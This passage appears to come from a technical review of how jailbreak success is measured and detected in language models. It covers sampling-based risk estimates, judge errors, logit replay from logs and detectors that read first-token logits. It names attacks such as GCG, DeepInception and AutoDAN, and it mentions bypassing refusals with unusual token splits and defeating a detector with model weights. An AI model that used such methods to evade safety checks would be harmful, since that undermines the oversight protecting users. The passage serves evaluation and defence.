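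If the 100 tokens include every token the decoder can pick, and the risk assigned to each branch is exact, the decoder-weighted score equals the expected share of harmful responses under ordinary sampling. An evaluator who wants only that share can estimate it by sampling responses, without scoring the branches.

### Asking the model again

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with random sampling at temperature 1, and a text judge scored the answers.

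| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These comparisons require only the tested model's text, the ability to query it again, and a judge, so they work without access to the model's logits. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie at 1.6% when judged on a single answer, but differ by ten percentage points when queried repeatedly.

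Sampling more answers per request can change which model seems safer under attack. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, applied the GCG attack to 100 harmful requests. With one sampled answer per request, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B, so Gemma seemed safer. With 50 answers per request, the rates were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

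Sampled text can also show something about how an attack works, which Park and colleagues treat as a question for logits. Beyer and colleagues plotted the judge's harm scores for many answers at successive stages of an attack. The scores fell into clusters: refusals, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers, and harmful answers. As GCG progressed, refusals became rarer, but the answers that did comply became hardly any more harmful. Finished answers alone therefore show that the attack works mainly by suppressing refusal. Sampling doesn't show at which token a particular run shifted toward compliance, but it can distinguish between explanations that a single success label cannot.

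The weak point is the judge. If it wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $f$, then a model that never produces a harmful answer still fails at least once in $N$ tries with probability

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents this problem using human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The human labels considerably lowered the reported success rates of several attacks, and attacks that generate many candidate answers had benefited most from the judge's errors. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before counting an attack as successful.

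At 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would produce a 63% failure rate even for a model that never failed, which is close to the figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. If errors were spread evenly over requests, a rate above about two in 100,000 would have pushed Olmo past its 17.9%, so a judge with the same error rate on every model can't account for Llama's 74%. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varies with the model under test. The large rise from one answer to 10,000 is probably real for most of these models, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

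Rare harm is also expensive to find by sampling. To have a 95% chance of meeting an event of probability $p$ at least once takes about $3/p$ tries, or 30,000 for an event of one in 10,000. Token probabilities make this cheaper. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample $k$ answers $y_i$ from the altered copy, and correct for the alteration:

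$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{altered}}(y_i \mid x)}\, J(y_i).$$

Suppose half of the altered copy's answers are harmful, and the copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce each harmful answer. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. In 500 answers, the copy would give about 250 harmful ones, while the original would be expected to give 0.05. This method, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires the model's weights, and its correction uses the chosen-token probabilities that the text leaves out. A text judge still supplies every $J(y_i)$.

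Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. For each of several hundred queries they computed $p$, the probability that the model gives a particular harmful output. They converted it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, took the ten highest scores, and fitted a straight line,

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b,$$

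where $1/n$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extending the line to a larger $n$ forecasts the worst query in a deployment of that size. When they went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

Most of those experiments used log-probabilities, because computing the probability of one fixed sentence takes a single pass through the model. But that probability doesn't include paraphrases of the sentence. Jones and colleagues therefore repeated the forecast on a smaller scale from text, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking each answer for keywords. The extreme values still followed a roughly straight line, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would exceed a probability of 0.5. The forecast can therefore run on text alone, though this test used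 at least a million generated answers.

Sampling works well for estimating how often a model does harm, but it is impractical for recovering the logit margin $S_t$. In principle, an evaluator could fix the response so far, sample the next token many times and estimate each token's probability from how often it appears. But a token with a probability of one in a million appears only about once in a million draws, and the margin depends on many such tokens. When Park and colleagues kept only the 200 likeliest tokens at each step on Llama, no more than 11% of either word list remained under any of the three attacks. The evaluator would also have to repeat the sampling at every step of the response.

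## Can the missing logits be recovered afterwards?

Recomputing the missing logits takes the model, the exact prompt and the response tokens. In principle, the logit vector at step $t$ depends on nothing else:

$$\ell_t = F_\theta(x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the prompt tokens and $y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}$ for the response tokens so far. Temperature and the random seed affect which token the decoder picks. Once that token is on record, they make no difference to the raw logits.

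This recomputation, or replay, is faster than the original generation. During generation, a model must pick each token before it can process the next, but in a replay all the tokens are already known, so the model can process them in parallel. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use replay in *DiFR*, a study of how customers can check that a provider ran the advertised model. They feed the prompt and response through the model as one sequence and get the logits for every position in a single pass. They put its throughput at three to five times that of ordinary generation.

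An auditor or developer with the model and complete logs can therefore recover the trajectory and compute all four measurements that Park and colleagues call unavailable to text classifiers. The pre-generation score doesn't require the response. A replay comes too late to stop a harmful answer, and a judge who has only the text can't run one.

Replay relies on an accurate log, because a model assigns logits to any text, whoever wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could produce an answer by other means and compute matching internal records afterwards.

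### Text that splits into tokens in more than one way

Many logs store text instead of tokens, and the same text can come from different tokens. In Qwen2.5's vocabulary, "The" is one token, but the tokens "T" and "he" together decode to the same word. The tokenizer always encodes the word as "The", but the model can occasionally write "T" followed by "he". An auditor can't try every possible tokenization, because the number of ways to split a text grows exponentially with its length, as *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) notes.

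Encoding a response's text again nearly always gives the tokens the model generated. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, sampled about 2,000 answers to maths problems in each of 12 settings, decoded them to text and encoded the text again. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, up to 5.2% of answers had different tokens after re-encoding. For the other three models, at most 0.39% did. Llama-3.1-8B, which Park and colleagues also tested, had 13 mismatches in 6,144 answers. Across all settings, the mismatches affected at most 0.08% of tokens.

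A mismatch can still distort every later logit in a replay, because each one depends on the altered tokens. Most of the mismatches Dong and Qin found were merges, where the model wrote two tokens and the tokenizer returned one. A merge moves everything after it one step earlier, which could change a crossing time by one step.

Maths answers may also be an easy test. An attacker who can submit tokens directly can deliberately choose an unusual split. Dong and Qin cite work by Geh and colleagues in which a model answered an unsafe request split this way, though it refused the same request under the normal split. If the log kept only the text, the replay would use the normal split, and the recomputed pre-generation score would be for the version of the prompt that the model refuses.

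The remedy is to save the token IDs, the numbers that identify each token in the vocabulary. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes an agent-training system that stores the IDs and log-probabilities at generation time and passes them on unchanged.

### The prompt as the model received it

A log may contain only the user's message, but the model received that message inside a template, usually with the developer's system prompt and any earlier turns of the conversation. All of these affect the logits.

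The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, so the same request can produce different outputs on different days. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that when a set of test runs continued past midnight, the date change alone altered the outputs for as many as 37.6% of the problems. They fixed the date for their reported experiments. An auditor who replays a log a month later with the standard template would have the same problem unless the log records the date.

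Conversations with tools add more ways for a rebuilt prompt to differ from the original. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes an interface that rebuilds the whole prompt from structured fields at every turn. If the model writes a control marker in the wrong place and the marker ends up in the message text, the rebuilt prompt encodes it as ordinary characters instead of the single reserved token the model wrote. Dong and Qin tested such rebuilding on cases they constructed. Reapplying a chat template preserved the text in two of six cases, and rewriting a tool call in the standard format preserved it in none of nine. Because the cases were constructed, these results don't show how often rebuilding fails on real logs.

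Logits are hardest for an outsider to recover from reasoning models, because these models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer and the answer's logits depend on it. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create a model response* lists reasoning tokens as available only in encrypted form. A customer who saved every message would therefore still be missing the tokens that came just before the answer. OpenAI could replay the run if it kept the reasoning tokens.

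### Rounding errors and the wrong model

Even with the right tokens and model, the recomputed logits will still differ slightly from the originals. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are handling. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that these differences can change the chosen token when the top candidates are nearly tied.

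Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding, using three types of graphics processor. At the usual 16-bit precision, the models produced different tokens on at least one pair of processors for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark.

Regenerating an answer is an unreliable way to recover its logits, because one changed token can send the rest of the response in another direction. A replay avoids this by keeping the recorded tokens fixed. While two processors were still producing the same tokens, the gap between the top two logits shifted by a median of only 0.063, compared with a median gap of 4 to 19, depending on the model.

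The difference between regeneration and replay affects Park and colleagues' own study. Their published archive includes the prompts but not the responses, so another team would have to generate new responses to score, and some would probably differ from the originals.

A shift of 0.063 is small compared with the effects Park and colleagues report. For Llama under MCM, the generation-time mean averages −1.42 on harmful prompts and +1.25 on benign prompts in the same format. Crossing time is more fragile, since recomputing the logits might turn a margin of +0.02 at one step into −0.02. The comparison is rough because Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the top two tokens, not the margin between word lists.

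Measuring noise in probabilities can understate the noise in the logits. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, repeated the same requests 50 times alongside other prompts and recorded the ten highest probabilities at each step. About 90% of them varied by less than 0.01 percentage points. But most of those probabilities were close to zero, where softmax turns a change in the logit into a tiny change in probability. The logits varied about as much for unlikely tokens as for likely ones. The logit margin averages raw logits, many of them for unlikely tokens, so softmax doesn't reduce its noise.

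Higher precision reduces the noise. With 32-bit arithmetic, Cooper and colleagues measured median shifts below 0.0001. When they also fixed the order of additions in the model's linear layers, all three processors produced identical tokens in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models, have recently adopted an approach to reproducible generation. A replay can be exact only if the original run also used such a setup.

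A replay on the wrong model is a larger risk. Providers often quantise a model's weights, storing them in fewer bits, and the log may not mention it. If the replay uses the right model and the original decoding was greedy, each recorded token should have the highest recomputed logit, apart from near-ties. Karvonen and colleagues extend this check to random sampling by having the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. More than 98% of tokens matched when both ran the model as specified. Their method detected four-bit weights within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. A subtler change, storing the model's cache of earlier tokens in eight bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect on the two smaller models they tested.

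One short answer therefore can't rule out every mismatch, but an auditor with many logs from the same system can pool them. The method works less well when honest setups differ a lot. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its components, running the same model with a different program changed the results about as much as the eight-bit memory did. In models of this type, the choice of components can also depend on other users' requests in the same batch, which aren't in the log of a single conversation.

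None of this helps once the model is no longer available. OpenAI's model list gives 10 August 2026 as the shutdown date for two chat models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3. A developer can archive a withdrawn model's weights, but its customers can't, because they never had them.

### Working from the top few logits

Someone who can't replay a run may still have the log-probabilities that an interface returned with the text. Park and colleagues tested whether these are enough to compute the logit margin. They took full logits from Llama for 60 responses under each of the three attacks, kept only the highest $k$ at each step, and recomputed the margin from the listed tokens that remained.

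| Attack | Logits kept | Refusal tokens left | Compliance tokens left | Correlation with the full margin | Steps with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 20 | 2.7% | 1.9% | −0.12 | 58% |
| MCM | 200 | 10.6% | 7.5% | 0.47 | 62% |
| GCG | 20 | 3.2% | 2.6% | −0.01 | 56% |
| GCG | 200 | 10.9% | 8.5% | 0.04 | 59% |
| DeepInception | 20 | 2.0% | 1.5% | −0.07 | 52% |
| DeepInception | 200 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 0.39 | 67% |

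With 20 logits, only one or two tokens per list remain on average. Under MCM, even with 200 logits, the truncated margin matches the sign of the full margin less often than a rule that always answers "negative". That rule would be right about 73% of the time, because the full margin is positive at about 27% of steps.

The earlier worked example, with ten tokens per list, shows the failure. Suppose its five highest tokens are also the top five in the whole vocabulary: "I" (18), "Here" (14), "To" (13), " can" (12) and "Sure" (12). The refusal list keeps "I" and " can", with a mean of 15. The compliance list keeps the last four, with a mean of 12.75. The margin falls from +2.0 with all the tokens to −2.25.

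A score that adds up probabilities hardly changes when unlikely tokens are missing, because they contribute almost nothing to the sum. The log-ratio used by Weng and colleagues is about 3.4 in favour of refusal with all the tokens and about 3.5 with these five.

The limit that Park and colleagues found therefore comes from averaging logits over fixed word lists. ProbGuard, the monitor by Huang and colleagues, avoids it by not using such lists, but it reads 50 probabilities at each step, more than the commercial interfaces below return.

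### What commercial interfaces return

OpenAI's API can return log-probabilities with the text it generates. According to *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, in the documentation of its Java library, a token's log-probability is available if the token is among the 20 most likely. In practice, the number of tokens with available values depends on the model. A user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that requesting 20 works on GPT-4.1 nano, which is not a reasoning model.

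For the GPT-5 series the best evidence is another thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, where developers had posted these results by May 2026:

| Model | Likeliest tokens returned per step |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Up to 5 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 1; requests for 2 or more fail |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 in one test, 20 in another |
| GPT-5.4 mini | A request for 20 fails |

The failures were server errors, so some of these limits may be faults rather than policy. Some developers turned off reasoning for their tests. Other GPT-5 models reject the request with a message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities.

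The newest models are less well documented. OpenAI's reference page has an example for GPT-6.2 Astra with an empty log-probability field, but the example doesn't request log-probabilities. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many providers' models, reports that the interface for GPT-6 Astra behaves like that of the GPT-5 reasoning models. If the similarity extends to log-probabilities, GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them whenever it reasons.

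LangChain, another maker of connecting software, documents a range of 1 to 20 tokens per step for Google's models. A setting in the software doesn't guarantee that every model supports it, and Hsiao's survey found no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.0 Pro or Claude. Companies that host open-weight models can provide more log-probabilities, but an auditor can download those models' weights and replay the run in full anyway.

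Park and colleagues suggest one way around a low limit. Some interfaces let the user add a fixed amount to the logit of a chosen token. A large enough addition pushes a refusal word into the visible top few, so the user can work out its original logit. Doing this for about 100 listed tokens at every step would take a great many requests. It may also be impossible on reasoning models. As of August 2025, Microsoft's Azure documentation lists both this setting and log-probabilities as unsupported on them.

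## How much of the signal is there before the first token?

The pre-generation score $S_0$ is available before the response has any text. On the 720 harmful runs, Park and colleagues found that it predicts attack success with an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.758 for the generation-time mean and 0.784 for crossing time. Measured as AUC above chance (0.5), $S_0$ has a little under two thirds of crossing time's predictive value.

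These figures pool 12 conditions that behave very differently:

| Model and attack | Successes out of 60 | $S_0$ | Generation-time mean | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GCG | 5 | 0.935 | 0.920 | 0.987 |
| Llama, MCM | 3 | 0.924 | 0.977 | 0.614 |
| Llama, DeepInception | 33 | 0.699 | 0.934 | 0.799 |
| Gemma, GCG | 20 | 0.723 | 0.725 | 0.629 |
| Gemma, MCM | 11 | 0.700 | 0.857 | 0.528 |
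| Gemma, DeepInception | 23 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Mistral, GCG | 34 | 0.745 | 0.631 | 0.705 |
| Mistral, MCM | 3 | 0.737 | 0.942 | 0.570 |
| Mistral, DeepInception | 48 | 0.542 | 0.521 | 0.667 |
| Qwen, GCG | 46 | 0.511 | 0.516 | 0.519 |
| Qwen, MCM | 24 | 0.536 | 0.595 | 0.685 |
| Qwen, DeepInception | 35 | 0.619 | 0.574 | 0.653 |
| **Average** | | **0.705** | **0.750** | **0.679** |

The AUC for $S_0$ ranges from 0.935 on Llama under GCG, with only five successes, to 0.511 on Qwen under the same attack. Park and colleagues orient each score separately in each condition so that a larger AUC means better separation. A useless score would therefore tend to have an AUC slightly above 0.5.

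Crossing time drops from first place to last when each condition counts equally, probably because it partly identifies the attack. Only 17% of MCM attacks succeeded, compared with 44% for GCG and 58% for DeepInception. When Park and colleagues halted every run that had not crossed by step five, they stopped none of the successful MCM attacks, so all of those had already crossed. An early crossing therefore makes it more likely that the attack was MCM, which usually fails. This information helps in the pooled comparison but not within a condition, where every run uses the same attack.

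The generation-time mean keeps its lead, but a smaller one. By the within-condition averages, $S_0$ has about four fifths of its advantage over guessing.

### The first step under another name

Because an ordinary decoder picks the first token from the logits at the last prompt position, $S_0$ and the margin at step one should be the same number. Their AUCs agree almost exactly on every model:

| Score | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
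|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | 0.852 | 0.555 | 0.647 | 0.738 |
| Margin at step one alone | 0.853 | 0.556 | 0.648 | 0.739 |

Rounding differences between two passes through the model could explain the remaining 0.001. "Pre-generation" still fairly describes when the score is available, since an operator can compute it and block the request before the model picks a token. But the score describes the distribution of the first token, not an earlier judgement that the model then acts on.

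From step two onwards, the logits also depend on the tokens already written. If a response begins "I can't", those words affect the next few margins, but a text classifier can read them too. Some of the generation-time mean's lead over $S_0$ may therefore come from information that is also in the text. $S_0$ doesn't depend on the response's words, but it is the weakest of the three scores in the pooled comparison.

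The model may hold early information about the outcome even when $S_0$ is weak. Park and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on hidden states from the first step. Its AUC averaged 0.765 across the four models, compared with 0.699 for the margin at that step. The gap was much wider on Qwen, at 0.717 against 0.556. The fixed word lists seem to miss most of the information in Qwen's first step.

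### Relative position

On harmful prompts, the average $S_0$ is 11.97 for Qwen under MCM and 0.62 for Llama under GCG, which says more about the models' scales and the prompt formats than about safety. Relative position, $(s-h)/(b-h)$, is meant to remove such differences. Here is the calculation for Llama under DeepInception, from the averages over all harmful prompts ($h$), benign prompts in the same format ($b$) and successful attacks ($s$, worked back from the published results):

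| Summary | $h$ | $b$ | $s$ | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | 4.43 | 6.50 | 5.15 | 0.72 / 2.07 = 0.35 |
| Generation-time mean | −0.11 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.70 / 0.83 = 0.84 |

The successful attacks were about a third of the way from the average harmful prompt to the average benign one at the first step, and most of the way over the whole response.

Park and colleagues plot the two values as a point, with $\text{RP}_A$ (from $S_0$) on one axis and $\text{RP}_B$ (from the generation-time mean) on the other. Llama under DeepInception is at (0.35, 0.84), which they label "in-generation bias" because $\text{RP}_B$ is larger. They use the label "pre-generation bias" when $\text{RP}_A$ is larger. The distance between two points is the straight-line distance.

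The main evidence that attack success rate hides something comes from pairs of conditions with nearly equal rates:

| Pair | Success rates | Positions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Qwen, both under DeepInception | 55.0%, 58.3% | (0.35, 0.84), (0.14, 0.31) | 0.572 |
| Llama under DeepInception, Mistral under GCG | 55.0%, 56.7% | (0.35, 0.84), (0.30, −0.17) | 1.014 |

Nine pairs have success rates within five percentage points of each other, and their median distance is also 0.572. Park and colleagues conclude that the same defence, applied everywhere, will work better for some models and attacks than for others.

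### Why frequent success shrinks the scale

The harmful average $h$ includes the successful attacks, so it moves towards them as they become more common. If $a$ is the attack success rate and $f$ is the average over failed attacks, then

$$h = (1-a)f + a s,$$

and subtracting both sides from $s$ gives

$$s-h = (1-a)(s-f).$$

For Llama under DeepInception, the success rate $a$ is 0.55, and the average $S_0$ over failed attacks works out to 3.55. Successful attacks average 1.60 higher than failed ones, but only 0.45 × 1.60 = 0.72 higher than the harmful average, because that average includes the successes. At a success rate of 90%, the same 1.60 gap would put successes only 0.16 above the harmful average.

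Park and colleagues describe $1-a$ as a bound on displacement in the plane and present the shrinkage as deliberate: relative position is most informative at middling success rates, and the success rate itself speaks for the rest. But $h$ is in the denominator as well. Let $r = (s-f)/(b-f)$, the relative position with failed attacks as the harmful anchor. Then

$$\text{RP} = \frac{(1-a)\,r}{1-a r}.$$

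When $r$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.8, relative position shrinks to 0.17. When $r$ is 1, it stays at 1 whatever the success rate. When $r$ exceeds 1, including successful attacks in the anchor can inflate relative position, as it does for Llama under GCG, where $\text{RP}_B$ is 3.08 with failed attacks as the anchor and 3.80 with all harmful prompts. The factor $1-a$ applies to the numerator and doesn't bound the coordinate.

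### Do the positions hold up?

To check whether a condition's distance from the origin could be due to chance, Park and colleagues shuffled its success and failure labels 10,000 times and recomputed the distance. After they corrected for testing 12 conditions, seven had a reliable displacement. According to the paper's text, the seven span all four models, but in its results three are on Llama, three on Gemma, one on Mistral (under GCG) and none on Qwen. The comparison of Llama and Qwen under DeepInception is therefore between a reliable displacement and one that failed the test.

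Attacks on Qwen under MCM succeeded 40% of the time, well within the range where relative position should work best, so a high success rate doesn't explain Qwen's absence. The shrinkage can't make a condition fail the test either, because shuffling leaves the number of successes and both anchors unchanged, and the factor $1-a$ therefore applies equally to the real and the shuffled numerators. Having very few failures does weaken the test, which matters for Mistral under DeepInception, where there were 12. The results also depend partly on the choice of judge, since Qwen under MCM does show a reliable displacement with either of the two alternative judges.

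Llama and Mistral each have three successes under MCM and similar displacements, 1.03 and 0.93, yet Llama's passes the test and Mistral's narrowly fails. The two largest distances among the nine similar pairs are both above 3, and each is between Llama under GCG, which has five successes, and one of these two MCM conditions.

The test of the distances between pairs is weaker. Park and colleagues resampled the runs within each condition to get 95% intervals of 0.237 to 1.026 for Llama and Qwen and 0.726 to 1.351 for Llama and Mistral. A distance can't be negative, so noise alone produces a positive value, and an interval that excludes zero is weak evidence of a real difference. They also argue that both distances exceed the typical width of the interval for a single condition's displacement, which they give as about 0.6, but the Llama–Qwen distance is only 0.572.

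The larger Llama–Mistral distance has a different problem, which is that Mistral's scale is reversed under GCG. Its benign prompts have a lower generation-time mean (−0.52) than its harmful ones (+0.16). As with Llama, the successful attacks average higher than the harmful prompts, at about 0.28 for Mistral. But the benign mean minus the harmful mean is negative, and dividing by it gives an $\text{RP}_B$ of −0.17. If the calculation used the absolute value of that gap, the distance would fall from 1.01 to about 0.67.

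Changing the anchors can also change which axis separates a pair. With anchors set once per model instead of once per condition, Llama under DeepInception moves to (0.84, 1.08) and Mistral under GCG to (0.08, 0.98). They are still far apart, but now almost entirely on the pre-generation axis, where they were nearly equal before. This change of anchors changes which coordinate is larger in five of the 12 conditions. Using failed attacks as the harmful anchor does so in only one, and a rank-based version correlates well with the original (0.86 and 0.92 on the two axes).

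The plane supports the claim that conditions with similar success rates can have different logit patterns, most convincingly for Llama and Mistral. It is much less reliable for determining whether the difference arose at the first step or later, which a developer would need to know to choose a defence.

### Detectors that use the first token

Several researchers have built detectors that read from the same early point in the run. These detectors classify each prompt, whereas relative position describes a whole condition. They are trained to predict different things, which matters as much as what they read.

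Hu, Piet and colleagues introduced MULI, an early detector based on first-token logits, in *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024). They first sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 to each of 200 prompts, half of them toxic. The share of refusals separated toxic from benign prompts with 80.5% accuracy. The logit of "Sorry" at the first position reached 81.0% without generating any answers. The logit also did better at low false-positive rates. At a rate of 1%, the share of refusals caught no toxic prompts, apparently because some benign prompts were refused all 100 times and no toxic prompt could score higher.

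MULI extends this to the whole vocabulary by fitting a logistic regression to the log-odds of every possible first token, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, it caught 42.5% of toxic prompts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.3% for the original Llama Guard. On a second dataset it caught 66.9% when trained on similar prompts, but training on either dataset and testing on the other gave only 31% and 33%. MULI's labels describe the prompt, so a toxic prompt counts as a case to catch even if the model refuses it.

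*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks slightly further into the response. It passes the 50 highest log-probabilities at each of the first five positions to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups. The method isn't strictly pre-generation, because every position after the first depends on the tokens already written. On Llama 2, it caught 99.75% of GCG attacks and every attack by AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts, with false alarms on at most 0.25% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna, it caught 79% to 99% of attacks, depending on the type, with false alarms on about 12% of harmless prompts. A version that used only the top five log-probabilities, but over 25 positions, caught 85% of attacks on GPT-4, with 9.5% false alarms.

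All the attacks in these tests had succeeded, and the harmless prompts were ordinary questions, so the classifier could do well by recognising an attack's format without learning to predict whether the attack will work. A control like Park and colleagues' benign prompts, which keep the attack wrapper, would separate recognising the format from predicting success.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use a single number, the probability of the likeliest first token. They expect it to be lower for jailbreaks, because the model is torn between complying and refusing. They add a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt, divide the logits by a temperature, and flag the prompt if the top probability falls below a threshold. The temperature can change the ranking of two prompts, as their example shows:

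| Logits | Top probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10, 8, 8 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Without the added instruction, the method's AUC for detecting jailbreaks ranged from 0.98 on one Llama 2 model to 0.05 on a Vicuna model attacked with AutoDAN. An AUC of 0.05 means the score still separates jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, but in reverse, because the attack made the model more confident in its first token than ordinary prompts did. Adding the instruction raised that AUC to 0.94. An attacker who knew the method and had the model's weights could still defeat it, lowering the AUC to 0.48 on a smaller Vicuna model.

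Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, don't use the logits of the answer at all. They put the user's request inside a grading prompt and ask a model, by default the same one, to rate it from 0 to 100. Instead of taking the number it would write, they read the logits of the number tokens at the first position, convert them to probabilities and compute the average grade. They do this once for maliciousness ($s^{+}$) and once for benignness ($s^{-}$), and combine the two:

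$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^{+} + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - s^{-}).$$

A request graded 80 for maliciousness and 30 for benignness scores 75, and the system blocks anything above 50. Without the benignness grade, the false alarm rate rose from 1.9% to 29.3%.

On Llama-3-8B, SelfGrader cut the average success rate of six attacks from 10.0% to 0.1% and let only 2.5% of the attack prompts through. Because the model already resisted about 90% of these attacks on its own, roughly nine in ten of the prompts SelfGrader blocked would have failed anyway. An operator may still want to block them, but the blocks are not evidence that SelfGrader can distinguish attacks that would have worked from those that would have failed.

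### Judging the prompt and forecasting the answer

Recognising a harmful prompt is much easier than predicting whether the answer will be harmful. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) classified prompts as safe or unsafe from the hidden states at the last prompt token, with an average AUC of 0.955 across nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. That is far above the 0.680 for $S_0$, but the tasks differ. All 720 harmful runs in the Park study start from a harmful request. A detector that only recognised harmful requests, even perfectly, would give all of them the same score and have an AUC of 0.5.

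Wang and colleagues train ForeSight on the harder task of using the hidden states just after the first response token to predict how the finished answer will be judged. They had three other models judge each finished answer and kept only the cases in which all three agreed. For each layer, a linear classifier selects the most informative dimensions, and the method averages those that behave alike. A small neural network then combines the results from all the layers.

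Wang and colleagues retrained MULI on the same labels for comparison. They report F1, which penalises both missed harmful answers and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect detector. On Llama-3.1-8B, ForeSight averaged 73 over five benchmarks and MULI averaged 54. MULI's accuracy on one benchmark was 53%, although it had recognised toxic prompts very well. ForeSight may do better because it uses hidden states instead of logits, because it has access to one more token, or both.

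The results for Qwen3-8B look even better, but some are based on very few cases. Only nine of the model's answers on the HarmEval benchmark were unanimously judged harmful, and the published scores for that benchmark are consistent with a test set of 94 answers, only one of which was harmful.

Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy is lower at the last prompt position than after the first token, and conclude that the first token adds information. This is plausible, but they trained the classifier on the state after the first token and did not retrain it for the earlier position. That mismatch could explain some or all of the drop.

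On the same 550 questions from the CatQA benchmark, all three judges rated 256 of Llama-3.1-8B's answers harmful, but only nine of Qwen3-8B's. A filter that reads only the prompt's text must give each question the same score for both models, while first-step logits can differ between them.

Even those logits can't show which answer a sampling decoder will produce. Wang and colleagues took 25 prompts to which Llama-3.1-8B had given harmful answers, and redrew the first token whenever ForeSight rated it as risky. The new answer was safe in 17 cases, though some answers might also have become safe with unguided redraws, which the test did not measure. For each of those 17 prompts, $S_0$ is identical for the harmful and the safe answer because the prompt hasn't changed. ForeSight can tell the two answers apart only because it acts after the first token. Even so, some of its false alarms come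 from sensitive prompts that the model goes on to answer safely.

With random sampling, this puts a ceiling on any judgement made before the first token. Suppose half of all prompts lead to a harmful answer 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A detector that knew these probabilities exactly would rank a random harmful answer above a random harmless one with an AUC of

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80.$$

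The first term covers pairs in which the harmful answer came from the riskier group, and the second counts ties as half. Better use of the prompt or the first-step logits could not raise that figure.

This ceiling doesn't apply to Park and colleagues' 0.680 because they used greedy decoding, where the prompt and the model determine the whole answer, apart from rounding. But $S_0$ summarises only the first decoding step, and finding the answer generally requires running the rest.

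## What does a change of sign during generation show?

Park and colleagues list sign reversal among the measurements a text classifier can't compute. A run counts as a reversal if its score before generation, $S_0$, is positive and its mean score during generation, $\bar S$, is negative. Park and colleagues interpret a reversal as a sustained shift from compliance to refusal while the model writes. They found one in 40.0% of failed jailbreaks and 7.7% of successful ones.

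In the paper's example, Mistral is asked the same harmful question under two attacks. Under MCM, the margin fell below zero at step 5, the mean was negative, and the attack failed. Under DeepInception, the margin first fell below zero at step 42, too late to make the mean negative, and the attack succeeded.

Converted to counts, the percentages look like this:

| | Failed attacks | Successful attacks | Share that failed |
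|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 174 | 22 | 89% |
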